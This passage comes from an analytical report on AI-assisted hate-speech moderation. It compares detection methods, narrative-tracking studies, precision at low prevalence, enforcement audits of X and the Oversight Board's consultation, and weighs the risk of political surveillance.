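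A developer could adapt CADET by replacing the style label with a framing label. The penalty would then have to cover four framings instead of two styles, and it would sometimes train the model to ignore a difference that should change the verdict. Meta's current rules, for instance, forbid calling most migrants violent criminals but allow calling them cheats, so a model that treated the two claims alike would get one verdict wrong. The penalty should therefore apply only to pairs of posts that deserve the same verdict under the policy.

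CADET's main drawback is its training, which needs a style label for every post and a careful balance between nine objectives. Once trained, it should take little more compute to run than an ordinary classifier. The separation may be incomplete. In a published example, CADET correctly flagged a post attacking immigrants but gave "immigration status", the correct target, a probability of only 0.01.

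### Aligning posts with what they imply

Another way to change the representation is to teach a model what each post implies. *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (Muhamad and Sari, 2026) uses datasets in which annotators wrote out the hateful meaning behind each implicit post. Its method, ImpSH, uses a form of contrastive learning, which moves the representations of related texts closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart.

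Earlier contrastive methods pushed a hateful post away from most of the other posts processed with it. That can do harm when hateful and acceptable posts discuss the same group in similar words, because the model may end up sorting posts by topic. ImpSH pushes each post away from just one well-chosen example. Its training objective for a hateful post is

loss = max(0, *d*(post, implied statement) − *d*(post, acceptable post) + α)

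where *d* is the distance between two representations and α is a margin. The acceptable post must be farther away than the implied statement, but by less than α. If several qualify, the method uses the nearest.

Suppose a post that accuses [GROUP] of cheating is 0.30 away from its implied statement, and α is 0.20. Three acceptable posts are 0.25, 0.38 and 0.70 away from the accusing post. Only the second falls between 0.30 and 0.50, so the loss is calculated with that one and is 0.30 − 0.38 + 0.20, or 0.12. Training reduces the loss by moving the accusing post towards its implied statement and away from the acceptable post. The loss reaches zero once the acceptable post is at least 0.20 farther away than the implied statement.

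Muhamad and Sari trained BERT and HateBERT on either the Implicit Hate Corpus or SBIC, then tested them on other datasets. Across eight tests, ImpSH raised macro-F1 by an average of 3.5 points over ordinary training, with gains between 0.2 and 6.2. It scored best or tied for best in five of them. It beat ImpCon, an earlier method that also uses implied statements, by an average of only 0.75 points.

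The implied statements seem to help, since a version of the method that replaced them with copies of the posts with words swapped for synonyms did worse in seven of the eight tests. But even with ImpSH, macro-F1 was between 59 and 65 percent on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 76 to 84 percent on the datasets used for training.

For framing, the result would probably depend on what the annotators write. If the statement for the fraud version is "[GROUP] are dishonest" and the one for the cost version is "[GROUP] are a burden", training would do little to bring the two posts together. If both statements say that [GROUP] do not belong in the country, the shared conclusion could connect them. Annotators would need instructions to write down that conclusion as well as the accusation.

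Writing these implied statements takes the most effort, because the method runs on a small consumer graphics card and doesn't need them for new posts. The model still makes mistakes when topics overlap. In one example, it placed a post attacking immigrants close to one that condemned an insult against them. The rebuttals in a framing test would be difficult for the same reason.

### Building class averages from a few posts

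A developer may not need to retrain a model to adapt it. Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025), in *HatePrototypes*, pass a small set of labelled posts through an existing model and average the resulting representations for each class:

μ(hateful) = (1/*n*) × Σ *h*(*x*)

Here *h*(*x*) is the model's representation of post *x*, and the sum covers *n* hateful posts. A second average represents the acceptable posts. A new post gets the label of whichever average it resembles more, measured by cosine similarity.

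The researchers trained two small models on each of four datasets and tested them on the other three. When they built averages from 500 posts per class of the new dataset, macro-F1 rose in 23 of 24 cases, by an average of about nine points. In the four cases where they varied the number of posts, 50 per class worked almost as well as 500, but five per class worked much worse.

The averages had an advantage in this comparison because they used labelled posts from the new dataset and the original classifiers did not. Some of the gain may come from correcting a threshold that suited the old data. Researchers could test this by using the same 100 labelled posts to choose a new threshold for each original classifier.

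Averages from another dataset also worked in some cases. A model trained and tested on OLID, a set of mostly explicit offensive tweets, kept 95 to 100 percent of its macro-F1 when the averages came from another dataset. Other combinations were less reliable. On one pair of implicit datasets, BERT kept 96.7 percent, but OPT, a model of similar size, kept 64 percent.

The method also improved models built for safety. Llama-Guard-3-1B, which had missed most of the calm attacks in *SoftHateBench*, improved from a macro-F1 of 52 to 70 percent on SBIC and from 53 to 62 percent on the Implicit Hate Corpus.

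Incitement remained difficult to classify. Models trained on the other datasets correctly classified only 40 to 58 percent of the incitement posts in the Implicit Hate Corpus, even with averages from that corpus. Some errors involved positive-sounding calls to action, such as appeals to group solidarity. A campaign that presents a group's removal as protecting one's own community could cause similar errors.

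An operator facing a new fraud framing could collect 50 violating and 50 acceptable posts about fraud. The acceptable posts should include court reports and rebuttals that name the same groups, because otherwise the averages of the two sets might differ mainly in topic. Proskurina and colleagues suggest building separate averages for each target group from hateful and neutral posts about that group. Separate averages for each framing might also help, because a single hateful average could fall between framings and represent none of them well.

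### Tracing a fraud post through a checklist

A system can also divide the decision into questions that do not depend on the framing. In *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026), an LLM answers ten yes-or-no questions about a post. Each question goes into a separate prompt with a short rationale and worked examples, and the LLM is never asked whether the post is hate speech. A decision tree trained on labelled posts then turns the ten answers into a verdict.

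The table gives the likely answers to the questions for "[GROUP] cheat to get what they receive. They should be removed", where [GROUP] is a nationality. The answers are based on the wording of the questions and a worked example in which someone accuses an immigrant group of crime.

| Question | Likely answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the post target people because of a protected trait? | Yes | It names a nationality |
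| 2. Is it derogatory about them? | Yes | It accuses the whole group of cheating |
| 3. Does it use slurs or negative stereotypes? | Uncertain | It has no slur, but the accusation is a stereotype |
| 4. Does it dehumanise the group or demonise it as a threat? | No | Cheating is not presented as a danger |
| 5. Does it blame the group or accuse it of wrongdoing because of identity? | Yes | It treats dishonesty as a trait of the group |
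| 6. Does it call for exclusion or unequal rights? | Yes | It demands removal |
| 7. Does it threaten or wish for harm? | No | It mentions no violence |
| 8. Does it call on others to commit violence? | No | It mentions no violence |
| 9. Is the writer serious and endorsing the message? | Yes | Nothing suggests a quotation or joke |
| 10. Would a member of the group feel attacked for their identity? | Yes | The accusation covers all of them |

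The checklist captures both the accusation and the demand, but the tree may give them little weight. The five most influential questions across the models and training sets that Girón and colleagues studied were 4, 7, 3, 9 and 8. Of these, only question 9 gets a clear yes for the fraud post, and that answer merely establishes that the writer is serious.

The answer to question 3 is uncertain and could decide the outcome, because the published tree for Mistral-24B begins with that question and moves on to threats of harm if the answer is no. The question's wording covers stereotypes, which suggests a yes, but in the worked example about crime the answer is no because the post contains only "a negative claim".

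The LLM would probably answer yes to question 4 for the security version, since that version presents the group as a danger. A tree trained on older attacks could therefore flag the security version and pass the fraud version, even if the LLM answered every question correctly. Developers can at least see where that happens and retrain the tree in seconds after labelling some fraud posts.

Girón and colleagues compared the checklist with a single direct question across eight LLMs and five datasets. They never trained the tree on the dataset used for testing. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a system scores a random hateful post above a random acceptable one. The checklist did better in 37 of 40 comparisons. Mistral-24B's AUC on HateXplain, for example, rose from 0.625 to 0.802. However, the checklist had worked examples and a trained tree, while the direct question had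 neither, so the gain may not come from splitting the judgement.

An ordinary fine-tuned LLM had a higher average AUC than the checklist in 16 of 24 comparisons in which the researchers trained both methods on one dataset and tested them on the others.

They nevertheless describe the checklist as more robust, largely because of a measure that divides a system's AUC on a new dataset by its AUC on the original one. This measure favors systems that did badly on the original dataset. For instance, after training on the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, the checklist with Llama-3.2-1B averaged 108 percent on this measure and the fine-tuned model averaged 99 percent, but the checklist's average AUC on the new datasets was 0.684, compared with 0.851 for the fine-tuned model.

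The checklist had a clear advantage in some cases. Mistral-24B fine-tuned on HateXplain averaged only 0.658 on other datasets, while the checklist version reached 0.901. Fine-tuning can therefore fail badly when the training data is unsuitable, and operators may not notice unless they test the model on other posts.

The checklist also needs ten LLM calls for every post. On a single graphics card, these took 0.17 to 2.7 seconds per post, depending on the model.

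### Splitting the judgement without extra training

In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) ran a fairer test of whether splitting a judgement helps. They mainly studied structured decision models, which take a text, a question and a fixed list of answers, and return a score for each answer. They compared six configurations of these models with two commercial LLMs, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, and two other systems that needed no further training.

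Every system classified each post both ways, and the instructions contained the same definition and rules each time. In the direct version it chose between "hate" and "non-hate". In the split version it answered separate questions, and a fixed rule combined the answers. For three of the four datasets the rule was

hate = targets a group AND expresses abuse

The fourth dataset, Dynamic, needed a longer rule that also covered intent and support for hateful organisations.

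Splitting the judgement significantly improved macro-F1 in 6 of 30 comparisons and lowered it in 11. In another 10 comparisons on HateCheck, it lowered the score in 3 and improved it in none. Neither commercial LLM improved significantly on any dataset.

Most of the gains came from correcting wrongful flags. One small model had labelled almost every comment in the Measuring Hate Speech dataset as hateful. Splitting the question corrected 1,255 of these errors, usually because the model classified the comment as abusive but not aimed at an identity. GPT-5.2's improvement on German welfare comments fits this pattern, since its direct answers had also flagged too many posts.

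A rule that requires several yes answers can also cause a model to miss hateful posts. If a model correctly answers yes to each of two questions for 90 percent of hateful posts, and its errors are independent, it will answer yes to both for 81 percent. Decider, one of the small models, caught 76 percent of hateful HateCheck posts when asked directly and 17 percent when the question was split.

Every decision model identified the group mentioned in HateCheck posts with a macro-F1 above 0.92, but none scored above 0.54 at naming the kind of hostile conduct in Dynamic, such as derogation or threats. Some of those categories were rare. Since a new framing changes the accusation, a split judgement may depend on the questions these models answer least accurately.

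Separate answers to the component questions still help an operator see why a verdict changed. Paschalides and colleagues caution against treating these answers as verified reasons for a penalty, because nobody had labelled the questions and a wrong answer could go unnoticed.

### Routing posts by the information they need

Some posts are easy to judge from their wording, while others require knowledge of an event or a conversation. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents FAID, a system that sorts posts into three categories and treats each category differently.

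| Category | What the post requires | What FAID does |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Its wording makes the meaning clear | A small BERT-based model gives the verdict |
| Targeted | It refers indirectly to a person, group or event | An LLM adds an explanation, and a small model classifies the expanded text |
| Context-dependent | Its meaning depends on missing background | An LLM infers the context with the help of written guidance |

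The router that chooses the category is also a small model, trained on five labelled posts from each category. LLM agents develop the guidance for context-dependent posts by repeatedly attempting ten training posts, reviewing the errors and revising the instructions.

FAID was more accurate than eleven other methods on all four datasets tested, two in English and two in Chinese. Its accuracy ranged from 69.6 to 91.3 percent. FAID's lead was sometimes small, as on the Chinese dataset State_ToxiCN, where it scored 74.7 percent and DuPL, an LLM-based method, scored 74.0. DuPL had a higher F1 on that dataset and one of the English ones.

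The main benefit of routing is speed. FAID averaged 0.7 LLM calls per post, while DuPL averaged 2.47. On SBIC, FAID took 1.8 seconds per post and DuPL took 6.4. Sending every post to an LLM might have been more accurate on some datasets, since the context-dependent branch classified 88.8 percent of SBIC's shallow posts correctly, compared with 81.6 percent for the small model.

The router chose the right category for 81 to 94 percent of posts, and replacing its choices with human ones raised the accuracy of the final verdicts by at most about three points. A much weaker router, which was right about half the time on SBIC, lowered final accuracy on SBIC from 82 to 52 percent. In a separate test, every branch scored above 52 percent on every category of SBIC posts, so misrouting may also have damaged the training of the branches.

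The FAID study has the weakest evidence of the six about unfamiliar attacks, because Wang and colleagues trained and tested the system within each dataset. The targeted branch also trained on the test posts themselves, using labels the system had guessed. An operator could do the same with unlabelled posts from a new campaign. But the branch keeps a guessed label only when successive versions of the model give the same one. If every version misses the fraud framing, they will all give the same wrong label, and training on it will reinforce the error.

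Routing could also create inconsistencies. All four versions of the running example state their meaning openly, so the router would probably send them to the small model. A post that replaces the group's name with "they" and mentions a local crime rate might go to the targeted branch, as a similar post did in the study. Two versions of an attack could then get different verdicts because different models judged them. A framing test should therefore record which branch handled each post.

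A simpler kind of routing uses the first model's confidence. Paschalides and colleagues classified posts with Laya, a fast decision model, and sent those with the lowest confidence to GPT-6 Sol. Macro-F1 improved on all three datasets they tried. This would not help with a fraud post that the first model classified as acceptable with high confidence.

### Choosing a remedy with labels for old framings only

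The remedies differ in what they require and in how far their tests resemble a new framing.

| Remedy | Labelled material | Work for each new post | Difference between training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADET | Hate and style labels | One small model | Explicit or implicit style |
| ImpSH | Hate labels and implied statements | One small model | Dataset |
| Class averages | About 50 posts per class | One existing model | Dataset |
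| xList-Hate | Hate labels for the tree | Ten LLM calls | Dataset |
| Split questions with a fixed rule | None | One answer per question | No task-specific training |
| FAID | A few posts per category and branch | 0.7 LLM calls on average | None, apart from the posts themselves |

An operator whose labels cover mostly identity attacks should first test how well the current system handles the new framing. If it does badly, class averages are probably the best remedy to try first, since labelling 100 posts is manageable and the existing model can stay in place. The operator needs separate posts for testing, and fifty violating posts give only a rough estimate of the miss rate. If the system misses ten of them, the true rate could plausibly be from 11 to 33 percent.

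If nobody can label posts with the new framing, fine-tuning a larger LLM on varied old labels is a reasonable alternative. In tests by Girón and colleagues, Mistral-24B trained on the Measuring Hate Speech dataset averaged an AUC of 0.910 on other datasets, compared with 0.742 for BERT. The same model failed after training on HateXplain, so the operator should hold out one of the old framings to test the model before relying on it.

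Muhamad and Sari's method makes sense for an operator that can write implied statements for its old posts, though the expected gain is a few points. CADET had the largest gains on implicit hate, but it would need to be redesigned for framing. CADET would also have little variation in framing to learn from if almost all the old labels concern identity attacks.

### Choosing a remedy without labels

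Without labels, an operator cannot train CADET, ImpSH or the checklist's decision tree on its own policy. It would have to borrow labels that may follow different rules, and a model trained on borrowed labels can perform badly. In tests by Paschalides and colleagues, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, scored at least 0.80 on the dataset it was trained on, but 0.27 on HateCheck after training on the Measuring Hate Speech dataset.

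The same researchers recommend starting with a strong decision model that needs no training, then checking it on a sample labelled under the platform's policy. Cost is a good reason to consider one. On HateCheck, the hosted decision model Jev had a macro-F1 of 0.960 and GPT-6 Sol 0.976, but Jev cost $0.033 per thousand posts and Sol $1.177. At ten million posts a day, Jev would cost about $330 a day and Sol $11,770. Jev scored much lower on real comments, at 0.69 on the Measuring Hate Speech dataset and 0.74 on HateXplain, so its HateCheck score is a poor guide to how well it would work on a platform.

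The operator should begin with one direct question and the full policy, and split the question only if the system flags too many acceptable posts. If it splits the question, the rule must match the policy. Meta's rules, for example, forbid both allegations of dishonesty and calls for exclusion against a nationality, so either should be enough:

violation = targets a protected group AND (alleges dishonesty OR calls for exclusion)

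Requiring both would let through a fraud post that makes no demand. But each alternative a rule accepts is another chance to flag an acceptable post. If a model wrongly detects each of three accusations in 5 percent of acceptable posts about a protected group, and these errors are independent, a rule that accepts any of the three will flag about 14 percent of those posts.

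## Tracking narratives over time and sending cases to human review

An operator who reviews posts one at a time cannot detect a campaign made up of individually acceptable posts, such as the accurate court reports discussed earlier. To detect such a campaign, the operator has to group posts that repeat the same claim and follow each group over time.

Human reviewers also lack this wider view. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) reports one practitioner's account that even a solid policy can be hard to apply because so much context is missing and decisions have to be quick. Review tools may not display everything relevant, and moderators who spend longer on a difficult post risk missing their performance targets.

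The same people can also use different framings. Two gunmen killed three people at the Islamic Center of San Diego in May 2026. According to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *X’s Enforcement Gaps on Dehumanization and Threats of Violence Against Muslims* (2026), the gunmen alleged in their manifesto both a plot to impose Islamic law and a multimillion-dollar fraud by Minnesota's Somali community. A reviewer who saw only the fraud claim would have no sign that they had also alleged a religious plot.

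### From 1.2 million posts to 41 narratives

*LLM-based Detection of Manipulative Political Narratives* (Schneider, Steuber and Dreo Rodosek, 2026) grouped 1,255,895 posts from X, Reddit and Telegram, about 80 percent of them in German. The X posts mention members of the German parliament and date from the two months before the February 2025 federal election. The Telegram messages came mostly from right-wing conspiracy groups.

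The pipeline has four steps:

1. An LLM reads every post and decides whether it contains a manipulative narrative. The prompt describes known influence campaigns, such as Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that cloned news sites. It tells the model not to flag ordinary criticism of the government, scepticism about policy or personal frustration about money.
2. A second model turns each remaining post into a list of 4,096 numbers, with an instruction to represent the post's narrative and motive. Posts with similar narratives should then have similar numbers.
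3. The software compresses each list to five numbers, and a clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN looks for dense groups. It sets isolated posts aside as noise.
4. A larger LLM reads each cluster and writes a one-sentence label with the main claim, the enemy and the manipulative angle.

The researchers had to choose a minimum cluster size. A minimum of 400 posts gave 41 clusters and left about 30 percent of the filtered posts as noise, while a minimum of 100 gave 118 clusters and left 44 percent as noise. They chose 400 because it left the least noise and kept the labels reasonably distinct. But a new narrative with 300 posts could not form its own cluster at that setting, so a platform that wants early warnings would need a lower minimum.

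The largest cluster contained 15,379 posts accusing the government of deliberately endangering German children by admitting violent migrants and hiding their crimes. Another cluster's label combined Islamization, threats to security and the diversion of resources, which correspond roughly to the identity, security and cost framings. When a cluster mixes framings, its size can stay constant while the campaign changes its argument. If each framing has its own cluster, the same change looks like one narrative shrinking and an unrelated one growing. An operator can find out which to expect by putting the four versions of the running example through the pipeline.

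To check the filter, one person judged 100 posts that it had flagged and 100 that it had not, without seeing its decisions. The filter had a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.92, which means that about 66 of the flagged posts were flagged correctly and about 6 of the unflagged posts should have been flagged.

The precision should apply roughly to the whole collection, but the recall does not, because unflagged posts made up half the sample and a much larger share of the collection. The researchers mention keeping about a tenth of the data after filtering. If the filter flagged a tenth of the posts and should have flagged 6 percent of the rest, its recall was about 55 percent. This estimate is rough because it depends on six missed posts and the check left out borderline cases.

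Schneider and colleagues expect the clustering step to remove most of the wrongly flagged posts as noise, but they did not measure this. Clustering probably does remove unusual posts. But one of the filter's errors was a post whose author would vote for a party only if it promised "remigration", a slogan for sending migrants back. If a thousand people independently wrote the same thing, their posts would be close together and could easily form a cluster.

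### Narratives that clustering misses

A second study, *From Repetition to Recognition* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026), compared clustering with building a network of claims. It used existing collections of news articles, advertisements and social media posts, most of which contain disinformation. In the versions that people checked, an LLM read each text in four roles, such as fact-checker and political scientist, and extracted up to three claims in each role. The software then grouped the claims with the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN or by finding closely connected parts of the network, and an LLM labelled each group.

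The PolyNarrative collection had two main topics, the war in Ukraine and climate change. When a simpler version of the clustering pipeline required at least 25 claims per cluster, only 2 percent of the labels were about climate. Lowering the minimum to 15 raised the share to 34 percent. The network method kept both topics at every setting. The standard scores for comparing labels with an existing list did not reveal the missing topic, and the researchers noticed it only when people read the output.

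A platform could lose a new framing in the same way. If thousands of posts attack [GROUP] for its customs and a few dozen accuse it of fraud, a high minimum could discard the fraud posts as noise.

The network method also produced labels based on a single claim, which made up 30 to 62 percent of its labels in the main configurations. HDBSCAN can't, because its clusters need at least two similar claims. Single-claim labels could give the earliest warning of a new narrative, but they create more work for reviewers. Lowering HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size to two produced 4,069 labels for PolyNarrative's 1,892 articles, too many for people to check.

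Two of the researchers judged whether each label could plausibly function as a disinformation narrative, and said yes to between 47 and 62 percent of labels, depending on the collection and method. They agreed moderately on these judgements (kappa of 0.50 to 0.58) but rarely on which narratives fell outside the collection's topics. In one run, at least one of them marked 53 labels as outside the topics, but they agreed on only 14. Recognising something new seems to depend heavily on what the reader has seen before, so an operator should have several people with different backgrounds look for new framings.

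LLM judges were a poor substitute for human annotators. The two models agreed with each other more than with the humans, and one accepted more labels than either annotator in every run, by 4 to 28 percentage points. On the network labels for PolyNarrative, the models identified at most 26 percent of the narratives that a human had marked as outside the known topics.

### An operating routine

Both studies analysed fixed collections and did not follow narratives from week to week. To do so, a platform would need to repeat the grouping. It could then use the results to update its matched test, which changes only the framing.

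The operator first looks for growing narratives. Raw counts can mislead when overall traffic changes, so it is better to compare shares:

growth = share of posts this week / average weekly share over the previous four weeks

Suppose the claim that [GROUP] hide their savings to obtain benefits normally appears in 120 of 2 million posts a week. This week it appears in 480 of 2.4 million. Its share has grown from 0.006 to 0.02 percent, a factor of about 3.3. The count should include posts that the platform has removed, or effective moderation will look like a loss of interest. The operator should also read some of the noise, because a new narrative is likely to start there.

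Someone then reads a sample and writes down the target, the demand and the reason. The operator only needs to add the new wordings if the reason belongs to a framing already in the test, but otherwise needs to add another framing, as with complaints about the Second World War in Poland. A narrative that already includes a demand for exclusion is worth rechecking because, in the American posts Gerard and colleagues studied, such demands often came before claims that the group was dangerous.

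Next, people label posts from the narrative, including some that the system did not flag. Suppose the system flagged 500 of 2,000 posts. Reviewers find 80 violations in a sample of 100 flagged posts and 30 in a sample of 100 unflagged posts. The whole narrative therefore contains about 400 flagged violations and 450 missed ones, so the system caught about 47 percent. Pooling the two samples without weighting them would give 80 of 110, or 73 percent. This is the same mistake as applying the German filter's recall to the whole collection.

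Reviewers also need a way to settle disagreements. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content*, annotators labelled posts from the social network Bluesky, reviewed all their disagreements together, and added rules for difficult cases to a shared codebook. An operator could do the same and keep the disputed posts as examples for future reviewers.

Grouping flagged posts can also reveal repeated errors. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found a cluster of posts labelled as self-harm that used an image of a person scarred by slavery to protest against the erasure of that history. A reviewer who saw only one of these posts might have dismissed the label as a random mistake. In a framing test, a cluster of wrongly flagged court reports would similarly point to a repeated error.

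The operator then reruns the matched test with the new wordings and acceptable posts to match. The result suggests what to change:

- If human reviewers cannot agree whether the policy covers the new posts, the policy needs clearer wording.
- If the policy clearly covers them but an LLM judge treats them as comment on public spending, the prompt is the first thing to change.
- If a trained classifier gives them low scores, it probably needs new labelled examples.

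The operator should change one thing at a time and repeat the whole test after each change, because a change that catches more fraud posts may also flag more acceptable ones. Policy changes are quickest to test on a model that takes the policy as input. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* describes COPE, a small model of this kind trained on several policies. Dave Willner, one of its two developers, said that retraining classifiers or human moderators after a policy change takes months.

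### Why most flags can be wrong when violations are rare

A test set with equal numbers of violating and acceptable posts can make a system look far more precise than it will be on a platform. Suppose a platform receives 1 million posts, of which 1 percent violate its policy. The system catches 90 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of the acceptable posts.

| | Violating | Acceptable | Total |
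|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 58,500 flags, or about 15 percent, are correct. On a balanced test set, the same system would be right about 95 percent of the posts it flagged. In general,

precision = *vc* / (*vc* + (1 − *v*)*w*)

where *v* is the share of posts that violate the policy, *c* the share of violations caught and *w* the share of acceptable posts wrongly flagged. For nine in ten flags to be correct in this example, *w* would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent.

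Automatic removal would therefore delete 49,500 acceptable posts to remove 9,000 violations. Reducing the reach of flagged posts is milder. X adopted a policy of making some content "less discoverable" in 2023, according to Axios' *Watchdog accuses X again of not moderating hate speech* (2023). But reducing reach would affect the same 49,500 acceptable posts, and an author who doesn't know about the restriction can't appeal it. If the system wrongly flags complaints about public spending more often than other posts, reduced reach could quietly weaken one side of a budget debate.

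Human review helps, but reviewing 58,500 flagged posts at one minute each takes 975 hours. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they judge 90 percent of violations and 90 percent of acceptable posts correctly, they will remove 8,100 violations and 4,950 acceptable posts, so only 62 percent of removals will be correct.

Many operators would combine these options with two thresholds. Suppose a stricter threshold catches 40 percent of violations and wrongly flags 0.02 percent of acceptable posts. Automatic removal at that threshold would take down 4,000 violations and 198 acceptable posts, so about 95 percent of removals would be correct. The other 54,302 flagged posts would go to human reviewers, and only 9 percent would be violations. If identity attacks receive the highest scores, most automatic removals will be identity attacks, while fraud and cost attacks wait for a reviewer.

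Narrative tracking makes better use of reviewers' time. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged posts in this example would contain about one missed violation, so random checks would take a very long time to expose a weakness. A sample of 100 posts from the savings narrative contained 30. Flags are also more reliable where violations are common. If 40 percent of a narrative's posts violate the policy, the same system's flags are correct 92 percent of the time. That figure is probably too high, because acceptable posts on the same subject resemble the attacks. If the system wrongly flags 20 percent of those acceptable posts, only 75 percent of its flags are correct.

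### Detection and enforcement on X

A post can stay up because nobody detected it, because a reviewer decided it was allowed, or because the platform did not act on a decision to remove it. Suppose 36 percent of violating fraud posts come down. The system may have detected 40 percent of the violating posts and reviewers removed 90 percent of those, or it may have detected 80 percent and reviewers removed 45 percent of those. The platform needs a better model in the first case, and a clearer policy or better review in the second.

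The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a research organisation, designed its October 2026 audit of X to separate these stages. The Center found 464 posts published by US-based accounts between 10 January and 9 September 2026, and then reported them to X. Any action X takes before a report relies on its own detection, and the audit calls this proactive moderation. Action after a report is reactive moderation.

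All 464 posts used explicit rather than coded language. Of these, 194 used dehumanising language such as comparisons to vermin, 160 called for the burning of mosques and 110 called for the killing of Muslims. The researchers found them all by searching X for keywords. The posts were still public, so X's proactive moderation had not removed them, although such wording should be the easiest for a detector to find.

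The audit doesn't show how often X misses such posts, because a search finds only those that are still up. If X had already deleted 95 percent of them, the researchers could have collected the same 464. The audit also doesn't test the effect of framing, since every post openly attacked Muslims. But a platform that leaves even open attacks online would gain little from a model that recognises subtler framings until it fixes the rest of its process.

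Once someone reports a post, failure to detect it no longer explains why it stays up. In an earlier test by the same organisation, X removed 11 of 30 reported posts, and the other 19 were still up on 9 March 2026, according to Middle East Eye. Thirty posts are too few for a precise rate. The Jerusalem Post's *Antisemitic social media content often stays online despite users flagging* reports removal rates of about 19 percent for antisemitic content that users had flagged and 18 percent for antisemitic content they had not. If the two sets were comparable, reporting made almost no difference to whether content was removed.

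Enforcement also varies between platforms. According to JNS's *X removed none of reported posts using anti-Jewish Arabic slur*, which covers research by the nonprofit CyberWell, TikTok removed 80 percent of the posts reported to it. Testers comparing framings should therefore report similar numbers of posts in each framing on the same platform, and record which posts were still up before they were reported, which were removed afterwards and how long removal took.

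Faster handling of reports does not guarantee better decisions. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, said on 14 October 2026 that it was still concerned about how X handles illegal hate and terrorist content, although X had improved its response times (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026).

### The Oversight Board's consultation

On 1 October 2026, the Oversight Board announced research that includes similar questions about testing and human review. It plans to publish guidance for any company that moderates with LLMs, not only Meta. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's LLM-based enforcement system, and will also draw on public comments and six years of reviewing Meta's decisions.

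It asked for comments on six subjects:

- how LLMs compare with classifiers and human reviewers
- how to route posts and pass difficult ones to people
- how to let models use context without adding bias or invented facts
- how well they handle less widely used languages, images, video and audio
- how to explain decisions to users and handle appeals
- how to test and audit the systems

None of the consultation's questions mentions framing, but a matched test would fit under the last one. The consultation is a request for evidence, so it does not yet recommend any method.

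After Meta announced its plans in March, the Board's co-chairs responded in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues called for independent oversight, regular audits based on actual performance, and human involvement in retraining. They also urged Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. Publication matters because outsiders cannot check conclusions that rest on confidential access.

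In one of the submitted comments, CyberWell, which campaigns for stronger enforcement against antisemitism, argues that coded language, humour and disclaimers can make a hateful post look harmless when a system lacks context. It also wants platforms to check usernames, comments and audio, and to apply the same rules to accounts with large followings. Its position reflects its main concern, which is missed hate. Its call for more context supports grouping related posts, but giving a system more information about users and their other posts can also reveal more about their politics.

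### When narrative tracking becomes political surveillance

Critics of narrative tracking can point to the two studies. Schneider and colleagues searched for politicians' names and had a model assess every post as a possible part of a foreign influence campaign. If the filter kept a tenth of the posts and a third of its flags were wrong, it marked more than 40,000 ordinary posts as manipulative. The model flagged the post from the person who made their vote conditional on a party promising remigration, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore ordinary political criticism.

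The pipeline also judged only the text of posts, which is not enough to establish that they are coordinated or foreign. Looking for coordination would require data on who posts what and when, and collecting that data would make the surveillance problem worse.

One narrative that both annotators in the second study accepted as disinformation was that markets produce energy better than government regulation does. It came from 99 advertisements in a collection about climate obstruction, which was a reason to suspect it, but many people sincerely hold this view. The guidelines told annotators that a well-phrased argument they found reasonable could still count if it promoted a misleading view, which leaves a lot to their judgement.

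In *How Hate Frames Target Marginalized Communities and Police Dissent*, Khan (2026) warns that regulating hate speech without understanding the power behind it can suppress dissent and fail to address supremacist violence. ECNL's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025) links LLM moderation to the right to take part in public decisions, which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects.

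The case for tracking is that it can reveal changes in argument that judging posts one at a time can't, and that platforms already scan most posts. Weekly counts can also show an operator which framings are growing without identifying who holds which opinion. The objection to tracking is much weaker when a system counts claims to decide what to test next than when it scores users or removes posts because of their cluster.

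ECNL wants its work to guide human rights impact assessments by the companies that build and use these systems, and it treats the ability to challenge decisions as a right. Upravitelev and colleagues want a larger, independent panel that includes subject experts to review new narratives before anyone adds them to an official list.

An operator can add its own limits, such as tracking only narratives about groups that its policy protects, deleting account names before clustering, and keeping the counts but not the posts once people have labelled a sample. It can also run the same tests on narratives from opposing political camps and publish the rate of wrongful flags for each camp. Most importantly, a reviewer should have to find a violation in the post itself, even if that leaves a growing campaign of accurate court reports online.
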